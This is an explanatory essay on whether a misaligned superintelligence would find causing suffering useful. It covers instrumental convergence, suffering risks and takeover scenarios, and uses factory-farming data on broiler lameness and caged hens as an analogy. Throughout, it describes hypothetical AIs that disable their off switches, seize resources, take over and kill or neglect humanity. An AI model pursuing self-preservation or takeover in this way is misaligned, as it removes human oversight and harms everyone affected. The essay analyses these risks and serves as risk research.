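# Whether Causing Suffering Is Ever Useful to a Goal-Directed Superintelligence

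## What instrumental use means, and what counts as suffering here

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of reasoning and planning. Most writing on how such a system could go wrong concerns extinction. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe the usual worst case as an AI that is indifferent to human survival and kills everyone while pursuing some other goal. They also discuss a less studied possibility, in which people survive, or the AI creates new minds, and those beings suffer on an enormous scale.

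Both outcomes involve a misaligned takeover, in which an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended gains lasting control over humanity's future. A common argument holds that little suffering would follow, because tormenting people uses resources that the AI could better spend on almost any goal. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how suffering could help such an AI achieve its goals, and on whose suffering is considered.

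### Final goals and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because achieving it would help with something else. Suppose a woman buys a train ticket to visit her brother. Seeing him is her final goal, or close to it, and the ticket is instrumental. If he turns up on her doorstep that morning, she no longer needs the ticket. Instrumental use means doing or keeping something because it helps to reach a final goal. The reason for it disappears when it stops helping or when something else does the same job with fewer resources.

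A goal-directed AI chooses plans by how far it expects them to advance its final goals. It need not feel any desire for those goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi, or to count the grains of sand on one Philippine island.

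Bostrom argues that even if moral truths exist, a superintelligent agent might not recognise them or act on them. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an agent could have all of that without whatever else it takes to recognise moral truths or be moved by them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan superbly around this preference.

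The thesis concerns which agents are possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not make every goal equally easy to build into a machine. He also allows small exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Even this version implies that an AI could become extremely intelligent and remain wholly unconcerned about anyone's pain, or could have other beings' pain as its final goal. Any reassurance therefore has to come from evidence about which goals AI systems will acquire, or from an account of what is useful for achieving most goals.

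Such an account exists for resources and survival. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) identified tendencies that he expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have unless something explicitly counteracted them. His later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) considers a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has reason to prevent that. More computing power and money would improve its play, so it has reason to get them, by breaking into computers or robbing banks if necessary. Nothing in its goal counts against murder. Scientific American has published a more everyday example, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee has reason to disable its own off switch. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) names the most obvious exception, a system whose goal is to turn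 itself off.

Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would raise the chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling any drive to do so.

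His claim about resources applies even to an AI with a modest goal. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on using spare matter and energy to check that it had made 32, if it had nothing better to do with them. By building and launching a single self-replicating probe, an AI would gain access to a large part of the observable universe. Much of the concern about suffering on a cosmic scale depends on this kind of expansion.

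Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom includes causing pain among the convergent goals he lists. Omohundro does name trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others own, and Bostrom observes in a footnote that human beings are physical resources and might be threats. These points explain why an AI might kill people, but they don't show whether causing suffering could ever help it gain resources, security or knowledge. Bostrom cautions that we can predict that a superintelligence would pursue these intermediate goals but not which specific actions it would take, since it might find methods that no human has thought of. He adds that rival superintelligences would complicate the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands.

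### Means, side effect and end

Suffering can relate to a plan in three ways, and a single clinical trial can include all of them. Suppose a hospital tests a new painkiller on healthy volunteers. A nurse presses a heated probe to each volunteer's forearm and records how much it hurts, with and without the drug. The pain from the probe is a means, because without it the drug would have nothing to relieve and the trial would fail.

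The nurse also draws blood every hour to measure how much of the drug is circulating, and the needle hurts. That pain is a side effect, because a numbing cream would remove it without changing the readings. Now suppose one nurse turns the probe up beyond what the protocol allows because he likes to watch people flinch. For him the pain is an end, so he would carry on even if the hospital had already lost the data.

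An action can be a means to a goal even when the pain it causes is not. The trial would work just as well if the needle didn't hurt. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni similarly says that slaveholders generally did not intend the suffering they caused, but permitted it because they gave their victims no moral consideration. He rightly makes an exception for corporal punishment, since an overseer who whips people to make them work relies on the pain itself.

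Whether pain is a means also depends on the available alternatives. If the hospital had a computer model of human nerves good enough for testing painkillers, it could stop using the heated probe. Such a model is a substitute, meaning a machine, process or simulation that does a sentient being's job without being sentient. A superintelligence would presumably have many more substitutes than a hospital has, which would give it less reason to use suffering as a means.

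Even proof that pain is useless to an AI would not show that the AI would avoid causing it as a side effect. Using numbing cream takes a little money and a few minutes. Hospital staff use it because they care about their volunteers or fear the ethics board. An agent with neither motive would have no reason to use it.

### What counts as suffering

Suffering is experience that is bad for the one who has it. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, and severe suffering is so negative in valence that many people would judge it worse than having no experience at all. Damage that is not experienced does not count as suffering, so a patient under general anaesthesia can lose a kidney and not suffer until she wakes. Similarly, an AI that killed everyone painlessly in their sleep would cause almost no suffering, even though the killing would be monstrous.

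Sotala and Gloor use medical evidence to show that people regard some states as worse than not existing. They cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. They concede that people who judge such conditions in advance may feel differently once they live with them. The choice of euthanasia, where it is legal, is better evidence because the people making it are judging the life they have. All of these conditions are far milder than extended torture, Sotala and Gloor's example of the extreme.

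Suffering also differs from dissatisfaction. Sotala and Gloor discuss research in which people living in slums reported more satisfaction with their lives than an outsider might expect. Satisfaction is a person's considered judgment of how their life is going. Negative feeling is a separate component of well-being and the better candidate for what "suffering" refers to.

### Suffering risks and their types

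Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with so much severe suffering that it would dwarf all the suffering on Earth so far. An older definition, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), refers to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, and Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) explains that "significant" there means significant relative to expected future suffering. Under this older definition, someone who already expects vast future suffering could regard an event as worse than everything in Earth's past but still too small to be an s-risk.

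The suffering in Earth's past is a high threshold because it includes hundreds of millions of years of hunger, disease and predation among animals. If an AI tormented every living person for a year, that would be worse than any atrocity on record, but it might not qualify as an s-risk under either definition.

Sotala and Gloor also distinguish three grades of outcome. An astronomical suffering outcome occurs when, at some point in time, some fraction of a huge population suffers so badly that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. A net suffering outcome occurs when, at some point, people with predominantly unhappy lives outnumber people with predominantly happy ones. It is pan-generational if the unhappy lives are still in the majority when everybody who will ever live is counted. A civilisation could therefore flourish on balance and still contain an astronomical suffering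 outcome.

For that reason, s-risks only partly overlap with existential risks (risks of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). Baumann gives an uncontrolled AI as an example of both, and an empty universe as an existential catastrophe that is not an s-risk. A civilisation that keeps its potential but runs on software that suffers would be only an s-risk. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering and extinction together partly because measures against one may make the other more likely.

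*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) gives the standard classification, which divides s-risks by cause into incidental, agential and natural ones. DiGiovanni supplies examples. Incidental s-risks are side effects of agents pursuing other goals. For example, a civilisation might force vast numbers of digital beings to do its computing, or seed other planets with wildlife. Agential s-risks are those an intelligent being causes on purpose, out of cruelty, as retribution or as a tactic in a conflict. Natural s-risks involve no agent. For example, animals may be starving now on planets that no civilisation has reached.

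These classes do not correspond to means, side effect and end. Agential s-risks include suffering both as an end and as a means, so a sadist falls in the same class as a bargainer who makes a threat and hopes never to carry it out. DiGiovanni places suffering in scientific simulations under incidental s-risks, but if a simulation is accurate only because its inhabitants are in pain, the pain is a means. Sources also draw the border between the classes somewhat differently. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists indifference to other groups among the sources of agential s-risks, whereas DiGiovanni treats indifferent exploitation as a typical incidental case.

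How the suffering relates to the AI's plan predicts what the AI would do better than its class does. An AI that uses pain as a means will switch to a better tool if it finds one. If pain is a side effect, it may stop or continue as the AI's methods change, and the AI will not care which. An AI that wants pain for its own sake will keep causing it.

### People alive at takeover and minds created later

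An AI that takes over inherits living people and animals that it did not design. Nobody doubts that they can suffer, and the AI has to kill them, keep them or leave them alone. Keeping some eight billion people alive takes food, air and space, so an argument that people are of no use to the AI is directly relevant to what happens to them.

The same argument doesn't apply to minds that the AI creates afterwards, because an indifferent AI would generally build a mind only if it had a use for one. The open question is why those minds would suffer. Sotala and Gloor describe two main ways this could happen. The AI might build worker agents that feel something like pain, if pain were the most efficient way to steer their behaviour. Or it might study psychology by running simulations of human beings detailed enough to be conscious, and delete them when it had finished.

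Created minds could also be far more numerous. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, which is more than a million billion for every person now alive. At that scale, everyone living at the time of a takeover could suffer terribly without adding noticeably to an astronomical total of suffering. An s-risk could begin long after the last human had died painlessly.

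Philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could suffer. Baumann argues that it is at least plausible, since several popular theories of consciousness, including global workspace theory, allow for artificial sentience in principle. He also argues that if the neurons of a sentient brain were replaced one at a time with chips that did the same work, it would be hard to say at what point the brain would stop being sentient. He accepts that the debate is not settled, and DiGiovanni also calls the position controversial.

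Which programs can suffer affects how many victims there could be, as well as whether there are any. Sotala and Gloor point out that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to run large numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, it would occur less often. If no program can suffer, the only minds at risk after a takeover are biological ones, either already alive or ones the AI breeds or spreads to other planets.

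## The argument that causing suffering wastes resources

The waste argument, which holds that an AI would have better uses for its resources than tormenting people, runs in five steps:

1. A goal-directed AI ranks its plans by how far it expects them to advance its final goal.
2. Few possible final goals mention suffering, so the AI's final goal probably does not.
3. Keeping people alive and hurting them uses matter, energy and attention.
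4. Other uses of that matter, energy and attention would advance the final goal further.
5. So the AI's best plan contains no torment.

Suppose the AI's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the standard example in this literature. A torture chamber would take steel, electricity and planning that the AI could use to make paperclips, so any plan that includes the chamber yields fewer paperclips than the same plan without it. The AI doesn't need to be kind to reject the chamber. It would also reject building a statue of its inventor, because that too would use resources it could put into paperclips.

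An AI whose final goal does not mention suffering will not cause it as an end. Whether it will cause suffering as a means depends on step 4, the claim that other uses of the same resources do more for the goal. This claim is obviously true of a chamber that produces only pain, but less obvious when the pain would yield something, such as information or a rival's surrender. The AI then has to compare causing pain with the next best way of getting the same thing, and the result depends on the alternatives available in each case.

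The argument that causing suffering wastes resources does not apply when the suffering is a side effect. Filtering harmful fumes from a paperclip factory would use steel and electricity, so a superintelligence trying to save resources would have a reason to let people breathe the fumes.

### Indifference as a danger and as a comfort

The idea of an indifferent AI comes from writing about extinction. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. He later put the point in economic terms, in a list of statements that he invited the economist Caplan (2016) to deny. In this version, an AI that leaves you alive gives up whatever else it could have made from you. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, likewise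 argues that human survival needs scarce resources that AIs may have other uses for.

The paperclip example comes from Bostrom, who in 2003 described well-meaning programmers whose mistake in a goal system produces a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, treats this as the canonical case of indifference and reports that nearly all serious accounts of superintelligence reject the hostile robots of film. He calls the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines farm human bodies for electricity, highly unlikely. Physics supports him, because a body gives off only the energy it took in as food, so machines that needed power would do better to burn the food.

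The account has changed little since. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say the most important concern is an AI that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for example by consuming resources they need.

These authors were all explaining why an AI might kill people it had nothing against. Such an AI would have no motive for cruelty, which is the reassuring part of the waste argument, but it would have no motive for mercy either. Eden's own example is that we farm pigs in cramped cages because we like bacon. The pigs suffer even though nobody in the example wishes them ill.

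### How many goals mention suffering

Some people argue from the range of possible goals that an AI's final goal is unlikely to include suffering. An AI could want to calculate pi, grow the largest possible crystal, fill space with paperclips, or pursue any of indefinitely many other goals. Very few of these require a human mind in any condition, and fewer still require one in pain. A suffering mind is such a particular arrangement of matter that an AI with an unrelated goal would almost never make one for its own sake.

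"Very few" is hard to turn into a number. There are infinitely many possible goals, so any share of them depends on how someone chooses to group them. One could split goals into those that involve people and those that do not, and give each group half, but other groupings would be equally valid and could give different shares.

The entries can be weighted by simplicity. Under a scheme that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed for ranking hypotheses, a hypothesis whose shortest description takes *n* bits receives a weight of about 2^-n, so every extra bit halves its weight. If a goal involving suffering human minds takes 200 bits more to describe than a goal about paperclips, it starts out 2^200 (roughly 10^60) times less likely. Two hundred bits is only about 25 characters of typed text, which is surely too few to specify a human mind from scratch.

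However, the length of a description depends on the language. In a programming language with no notion of a person, a definition of human pain might take billions of bits. A system that has learned from human writing already represents people and pain, so a goal could refer to them with a short pointer. Changing the language provably alters description lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be enormous, and here it could far exceed the 200 bits. Living people are even easier to describe briefly, because a goal can pick them out as "whoever built this machine" without specifying their neurons.

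In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the simplicity argument a practical form. He argued that a programmer in a hurry would install a simple, meaningless goal because it is easier for people to code and easier for an AI to learn. This fits an AI whose programmer writes down its goal. Developers of today's leading systems instead train a network on vast amounts of human text and then reward it for behaviour they like, without writing a goal into it.

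### Goals that come from training

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects to reasoning about AI goals as if nobody had chosen them. One of the mathematical results on power-seeking that he criticises shows that rearranging a desirable reward function (the rule that scores an AI's behaviour) can produce many undesirable ones. Thorstad replies that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. Most ways of assembling car parts produce something that won't drive, but this is very little evidence about the cars that manufacturers sell. Similarly, a theorem about goals picked without judgement shows at most that designers should use judgement when picking them.

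The objection applies equally to the reassuring claim about suffering. Developers try to build AIs that help people, please them or obey them. When they fail, the resulting goal is still more likely to involve people than a goal drawn at random. Some of these goals would be kind, while others might lead an AI to treat people in ways nobody intended. Counting possible goals can't show how the extra probability divides between the two, because that depends on what a system learns from human data. Thorstad remarks that it is hard to prove something from nothing, and although he had alarming conclusions in mind, the same is true of reassuring ones.

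Even so, a goal that came from human data need not involve living people. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that is trained to make humans smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Another AI, rewarded through a button that people press when pleased, fills the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. Both AIs replace people with something that takes fewer resources. If real systems behaved like this, training on human data would weaken the second premise much less than it first seems to. But both stories are thought experiments with a single crude training signal, and a system trained on a large amount of human writing may acquire very different goals.

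Thorstad also points out that an agent can have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The waste argument assumes an AI without such values. An AI with even modest scruples would avoid tormenting people whether or not doing so wasted resources. Thorstad cites evidence that existing systems reproduce many human moral judgements, but accepts that a system could make such judgements without acting on them.

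Nate Soares and one of his readers disagree about how likely an AI is to have such scruples. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that getting an AI to care about people even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the full problem of giving it the right goals. The reader replied that an AI with messy values drawn from human culture might well respect the boundaries of beings who already exist, without wanting to create more of them. Neither proposes an experiment that would settle the question.

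The second premise is safest when stated as a conditional. If an AI's final goal is not about suffering, the AI won't cause suffering for its own sake. That is true however developers choose or train goals. But the objections undermine confidence that an AI's final goal won't be about suffering, and especially any figure like one in 10^60.

### The cost of eight billion people

The third premise is that people use up resources. A person gives off about 100 watts of heat, averaged over a day, all of it from food, so eight billion people use about 8 × 10^11 watts. That is about 2.1 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or two parts in a million billion.

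An AI could still find another use for that energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if the AI's hardware were as efficient as brain tissue, it could run the equivalent of five brains on the energy in one person's food. The share is tiny, but step 4 of the argument is only that the AI has a better use for the energy.

Yudkowsky makes this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that light could still reach the Earth, it would lose 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion. Arnault doesn't send the money, even though he wouldn't notice the loss.

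Yudkowsky's figure is about 200,000 times the food energy people need, because most sunlight falls on oceans, deserts and ice. On his scale, the food energy of all humanity would cost Arnault about a thirtieth of a cent. Growing or manufacturing the food would multiply the energy required, but an AI could still keep people alive in compact shelters using far less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. The method that used the least energy might therefore look very little like life on Earth now, and it would not be designed for comfort.

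The example supports the waste argument in one respect. Arnault would not send $77 without a reason, and being rich does not give him one. Likewise, an AI with no reason to torment anybody would not spend a thirtieth of a cent on it, let alone maintain billions of victims for centuries.

The same figures also show that an AI would need only a very small reason to spare people. Commenting on Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. He argued that even a tiny preference about human survival would matter more than so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's yearly output is about $100, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI might have an equally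 slight reason to keep people alive, or might expect another powerful agent to compensate it for doing so.

Soares puts more weight on speed. He argues that burning the biosphere (all living matter on Earth) would give an AI a burst of energy, and that expanding sooner would let it reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. Christiano calls the energy gain a rounding error. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, which would barely reduce what it could eventually reach. Soares answered that he was writing only about an utterly indifferent AI. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of Yudkowsky's essay, noted that his argument about sunlight is likewise limited to superintelligences that don't care about us.

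They agree that keeping people alive takes few resources, and differ mainly over whether an AI would have any reason to do it. Even if it does, that reason may not extend to sparing them pain. Let *c* be the extra resources needed to keep people comfortable once they are alive, and *C* the value that the AI places on their comfort, measured in the same resources. The AI provides comfort only if *C* is greater than *c*. An AI might value human survival very highly and still set *C* at zero, in which case it would not spend even a small amount of resources on painkillers.

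If an AI kept a few thousand people as a biological archive, or as goods to sell to a distant buyer, it would treat an infection that threatened the stock and ignore a toothache. It would not torment them, since that would take effort and might damage them. How good or bad their lives were would depend on whichever adequate housing used the fewest resources.

Torment follows the same rule. If tormenting someone uses resources that the AI values at *t*, and the AI values the torment at *T*, it will go ahead whenever *T* is greater than *t*. For an AI with no use for torment, *T* is zero. But *t* is so small compared with the output of a star that a very faint wish for someone's pain, or a very minor use for it, would be enough. Christiano makes the same point when he writes that tiny preferences "one way or the other" would dominate. The waste argument rules out using large amounts of resources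 for no purpose, but it gives little protection against torment that serves a purpose and uses few resources.

### Useful minds and spare resources

The argument doesn't cover minds that the AI builds as workers, because running them may be the better use of resources described in step 4. The AI would remove their suffering only if the suffering slowed them down or used extra energy. Designing a painless version might also take effort, in which case the AI would save resources by leaving the design alone.

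A small share of a large energy supply can also sustain a great deal of suffering. A millionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^20 watts, which would run a workforce of nearly 4 × 10^18 suffering minds at 100 watts each. That is some 500 million times the present human population.

The argument weakens further when an AI's goal is easy to satisfy. In 2016, Lukas Gloor, Sotala's co-author, described such AIs, such as a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep one paperclip safe, and an AI whose only goal is its own reward signal. He argued that they would have much more room than a paperclip maximiser for computations that are useful as a means to their goals.

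An extra watt is worth less to the protector than to the maximiser. The maximiser could use every watt to make paperclips, so it would run a simulation only if it expected to end up with more paperclips as a result. Suppose that the protector can make its paperclip safe to within one chance in a billion by using a millionth of the Sun's output. It can use the rest of its resources only to reduce that remaining risk. It may still do so, as Bostrom's AI with 32 paperclips might go on counting, because it has no other use for them. It could therefore be worth running a simulation of hostile civilisations that had almost no chance of revealing a new danger. Even if the simulation's inhabitants suffered, running it would take no resources that the AI had a better use for.

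Spare resources give the protector no motive for cruelty. They also make mercy easier, since an AI that has already done nearly everything it can for its goal gives up almost nothing by acting on a slight preference for other beings' comfort. Without any such preference, what happens depends on whether marginally useful computations involve sentience, and the waste argument has no bearing on whether they do.

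### What death or neglect would be like

The waste argument leads people to expect that humans would die or be neglected. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats survival as a niche scenario and says that the AI would most likely consume the Earth for its resources. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that people "tend to die as a side effect" when AIs that don't care about them use up the world's resources. The amount of suffering would depend on how people died.

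An AI might kill everyone quickly because, as Soares points out, people who have built one superintelligence could build another. He expects that killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. A slow attack would also give people time to fight back. Fast methods generally cause less suffering than slow ones. But if a painless poison and an agonising one were equally fast and reliable and required the same resources, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no preference between them.

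A less capable AI might have to fight. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Soares's essay, thinks a bloody and horrible conflict between AIs and people is reasonably likely. People would then suffer as they do in any large war, from burns, crushed limbs and untreated wounds, as well as any injuries caused by new weapons.

The AI might also ignore people and take the resources they need to live. Soares expects the Earth to freeze if an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Even if waste heat from the collectors kept the ground warm, harvests would fail because plants can't use infrared light to grow. Christiano thinks a ruined climate is more plausible and more important. An AI that industrialised as fast as it could would make the planet uninhabitable as a by-product, and many people would die of heat, thirst and hunger before the last places became unlivable.

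Starvation is slow. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 lived for between 46 and 73 days without food, with water and medical attention. In famines many people die sooner, often of infections that a well-fed body would survive. If eight billion people each took two months to starve, they would endure about 1.3 billion person-years of hunger in total. This would be among the worst things ever to happen to humanity, though far short of a suffering risk. Tens of billions of farmed animals also depend on people, and those in closed sheds would die of thirst or heat within days after the pumps and fans stopped.

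Neglect could also leave survivors. An AI might take over the mines, factories and power stations but leave most farmland alone. Without industry, most of the present population would have to die before the rest could feed themselves, since the world supported only roughly a billion people around 1800, before synthetic fertiliser and modern medicine. The survivors' descendants might then live for centuries with toothache, obstructed births and infected wounds, with no prospect of rebuilding modern medicine. The AI would not have caused any of this on purpose, and it could end much of it using negligible resources, but the waste argument is not a reason for it to do so.

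## Factory farming as a precedent for suffering caused by efficiency

An AI that kept people in whatever housing used the fewest resources would treat them much as poultry companies treat chickens. The companies gain nothing from a bird's pain, and would raise birds that felt no pain if they cost the same. Baumann calls factory farming structurally similar to an incidental s-risk, though smaller. Producers looked for the cheapest way to supply meat to millions of people, and the method they found happened to involve immense suffering.

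People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which compiles data from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The total rose by about 1.85% that year, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens. In 2023, Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* put the number of chickens slaughtered at around 74 billion a year, more than ten times as many as in 1960. These totals are approximate because some governments report late or leave out species. An estimated 74% of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any one time, live on factory farms, according to a figure cited by Green Queen, a food news site.

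Factory farming is probably the largest case of people causing suffering without wanting to. DiGiovanni thinks its rise plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, though anyone who counts the suffering of wild animals over hundreds of millions of years will doubt that.

### How breeding for growth makes chickens lame

A chicken company sells meat by weight and pays for heating and shed space by the day. A bird that reaches slaughter weight sooner costs less to raise, so for decades breeders have chosen fast-growing birds as parents. Our World in Data describes an experiment that compared strains typical of 1957 and 1978 with one sold in 2005. At 56 days old, the 1957 birds weighed just under a kilogram, the 1978 birds 1.8 kilograms and the 2005 birds up to 4.2 kilograms. The newer birds also turned feed into meat more efficiently.

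Broiler chickens' muscles grow faster than their bones can adapt. A heavy breast also moves a bird's centre of gravity forward, which puts more load on its joints. Affected birds walk less, which weakens their legs further. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a 2023 opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, notes that lame birds also go hungry and thirsty when they can't reach the feed and water lines.

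Crowding more birds into a shed spreads the cost of the building over more meat, but it leaves them less room to exercise, adds ammonia and moisture to the litter, and makes it harder for them to lose heat.

### Measuring the harm

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) measured how common lameness was among broiler chickens in Britain. The researchers sent 18 trained vets to 176 flocks belonging to five companies that together produced over half the country's chicken. About three days before each flock went to slaughter, the vets watched at least 250 birds walk, at ten randomly chosen places in the shed, and scored each one from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand).

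The vets scored about 51,000 birds at an average age of 40 days. Knowles and colleagues estimated that 27.6% of birds scored 3 or more and that 3.3% could barely walk or couldn't walk at all. They chose 3 as the threshold because experiments with painkillers suggest birds at that level can be in pain. The true figures were probably higher, since the companies had volunteered for the survey and had policies of culling severely lame birds.

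The survey is old, but *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026), a review of 57 publications, concludes that decades of progress in breeding and nutrition have not eliminated locomotor problems. They warn against blaming growth alone, because infections, diet and lack of exercise also contribute. A 2025 experiment, *Fast growth rate is associated with musculoskeletal biomechanical imbalance*, compared 90 birds from three strains at equal weights. The fast-growing birds walked worse than both slower strains at 2 and 3 kilograms.

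A Danish paper from August 2026, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. But it examined birds that had died on farms or that farmers had killed, so it provides little evidence about how well the surviving birds could walk.

Welfare Footprint's *The Better Chicken Commitment* tries to convert such findings into time spent in pain. It estimates how long each condition lasts, how intense the pain is and what share of birds have it, and then averages over all birds. "Disabling" pain, the second worst of four grades of intensity, is continuous distress that prevents any enjoyment. With "hurtful" pain, one grade milder, the animal is aware of the pain most of the time but can still eat and forage.

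The Better Chicken Commitment is a set of voluntary standards that includes slower-growing breeds and more space. Welfare Footprint estimates that a bird raised to these standards avoids at least 33 hours of disabling pain, with a range of 13 to 53. That is a reduction of about 66%, which implies that a conventional bird spends some 50 hours of its six-week life in such pain. Welfare Footprint also estimates that the bird avoids 79 hours of hurtful pain, but the range is −99 to 260, so the standards might increase this kind of pain. The figures depend on experts' judgements of how bad each condition feels, and there is little data on when lameness begins.

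The worst-off birds may be the parents of the chickens people eat. Meat chickens die at about six weeks, but their parents have to live long enough to breed, and they would become obese and less fertile if they ate freely. Producers therefore feed them very little, in some cases only every other day. Welfare Footprint estimates that a mother bird from a fast-growing strain endures at least 2,000 hours of disabling pain from hunger. Her hunger is a side effect, because a drug that removed the feeling and kept her thin would suit producers just as well.

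### Hens in cages

Egg producers have bred hens to lay more eggs. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* reports that the hen's wild ancestor lays around a dozen eggs a year. Commercial hens laid about 80 in 1900 and often lay around 300 now. Some of the calcium in the eggshells probably comes from the hen's own skeleton, and her brittle breastbone often breaks.

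There are about 8.3 billion laying hens in the world. Compassion in World Farming's *Review of Global Egg Production 2023* (2023) estimates that 84.2% of commercial hens live in cages, mostly barren ones. According to Welfare Footprint, a barren cage usually gives each bird 430 to 450 square centimetres, about 70% of a sheet of A4 paper. Hens in these cages can't nest, forage or dustbathe, and they often peck at themselves or their neighbours until they draw blood. In many countries producers deal with the pecking by cutting off part of each hen's beak, which costs far less than giving her more room.

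Welfare Footprint estimates that a hen in an aviary, an indoor system without cages, spends 275 fewer hours in disabling pain than a caged hen and 2,313 fewer in hurtful pain. A hen lays for 40 to 60 weeks, so the difference comes to roughly one hour of disabling pain and eight hours of hurtful pain per egg. But hens in aviaries may break more bones because they have room to fly into things, though studies disagree, and hens spend about the same few minutes in the most severe pain in every system.

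### What prevention costs

Nearly every remedy for lameness reduces output. Welfare Footprint's slower-growing bird takes 56 days to reach the weight that a conventional bird reaches in 42, so a shed can raise three flocks in 168 days instead of four, not counting time for cleaning. Each bird also eats for two more weeks. Longer nights improve birds' walking, probably because birds eat little in the dark and so grow more slowly. Knowles and colleagues expected the changes they identified to reduce growth and production.

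The Stockholm Environment Institute describes production costs under the European version of the commitment as "slightly higher", but AVEC, the trade association of European poultry producers, estimated in 2024 that the cost of a kilogram of meat would rise by 37.5%. AVEC has an interest in a high estimate, and its figure covers reduced crowding as well as slower-growing breeds. The percentage increase in shop prices would be smaller if transport and retail costs stayed the same.

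Under either estimate, the cost is small compared with the pain the reform would prevent. Sparing a 2.5-kilogram bird 33 hours of disabling pain works out to about 13 hours per kilogram. Even if the reform added a dollar to the cost of each kilogram, preventing an hour of disabling pain would cost less than eight cents. But a company that adopts the reform alone risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't.

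A reform that reduces suffering per animal can have an uncertain effect on total suffering. Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens* describes a model in which disabling pain fell by 75% per bird in one American scenario. But slower-growing birds live longer, which makes the effect across the industry harder to judge.

Breeding can reduce lameness without giving up growth. Lisiecka and colleagues cite records from commercial breeding lines in which several measures of leg health improved substantially over 25 years. In the British survey, only 8.5% of birds at one company scored 3 or more on the first visit, compared with 22.7% to 29.7% at the other four. Companies in the existing industry can therefore avoid much of the pain when they have a reason to.

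### The conditions, applied to humans

Poultry farming causes so much suffering because the animals' bodies make something people want, no substitute makes it for less, and the people who use the animals give little weight to their welfare. When one of these conditions fails, people use fewer animals or use them differently. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960, because cars and tractors did their work for less. The European Union gave some weight to hens' welfare when it banned barren cages from 2012, and many producers moved their birds to larger cages with nests and perches.

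An indifferent AI would have less reason than any farmer to protect welfare, because some consumers pay farmers extra to treat animals better and some governments require it.

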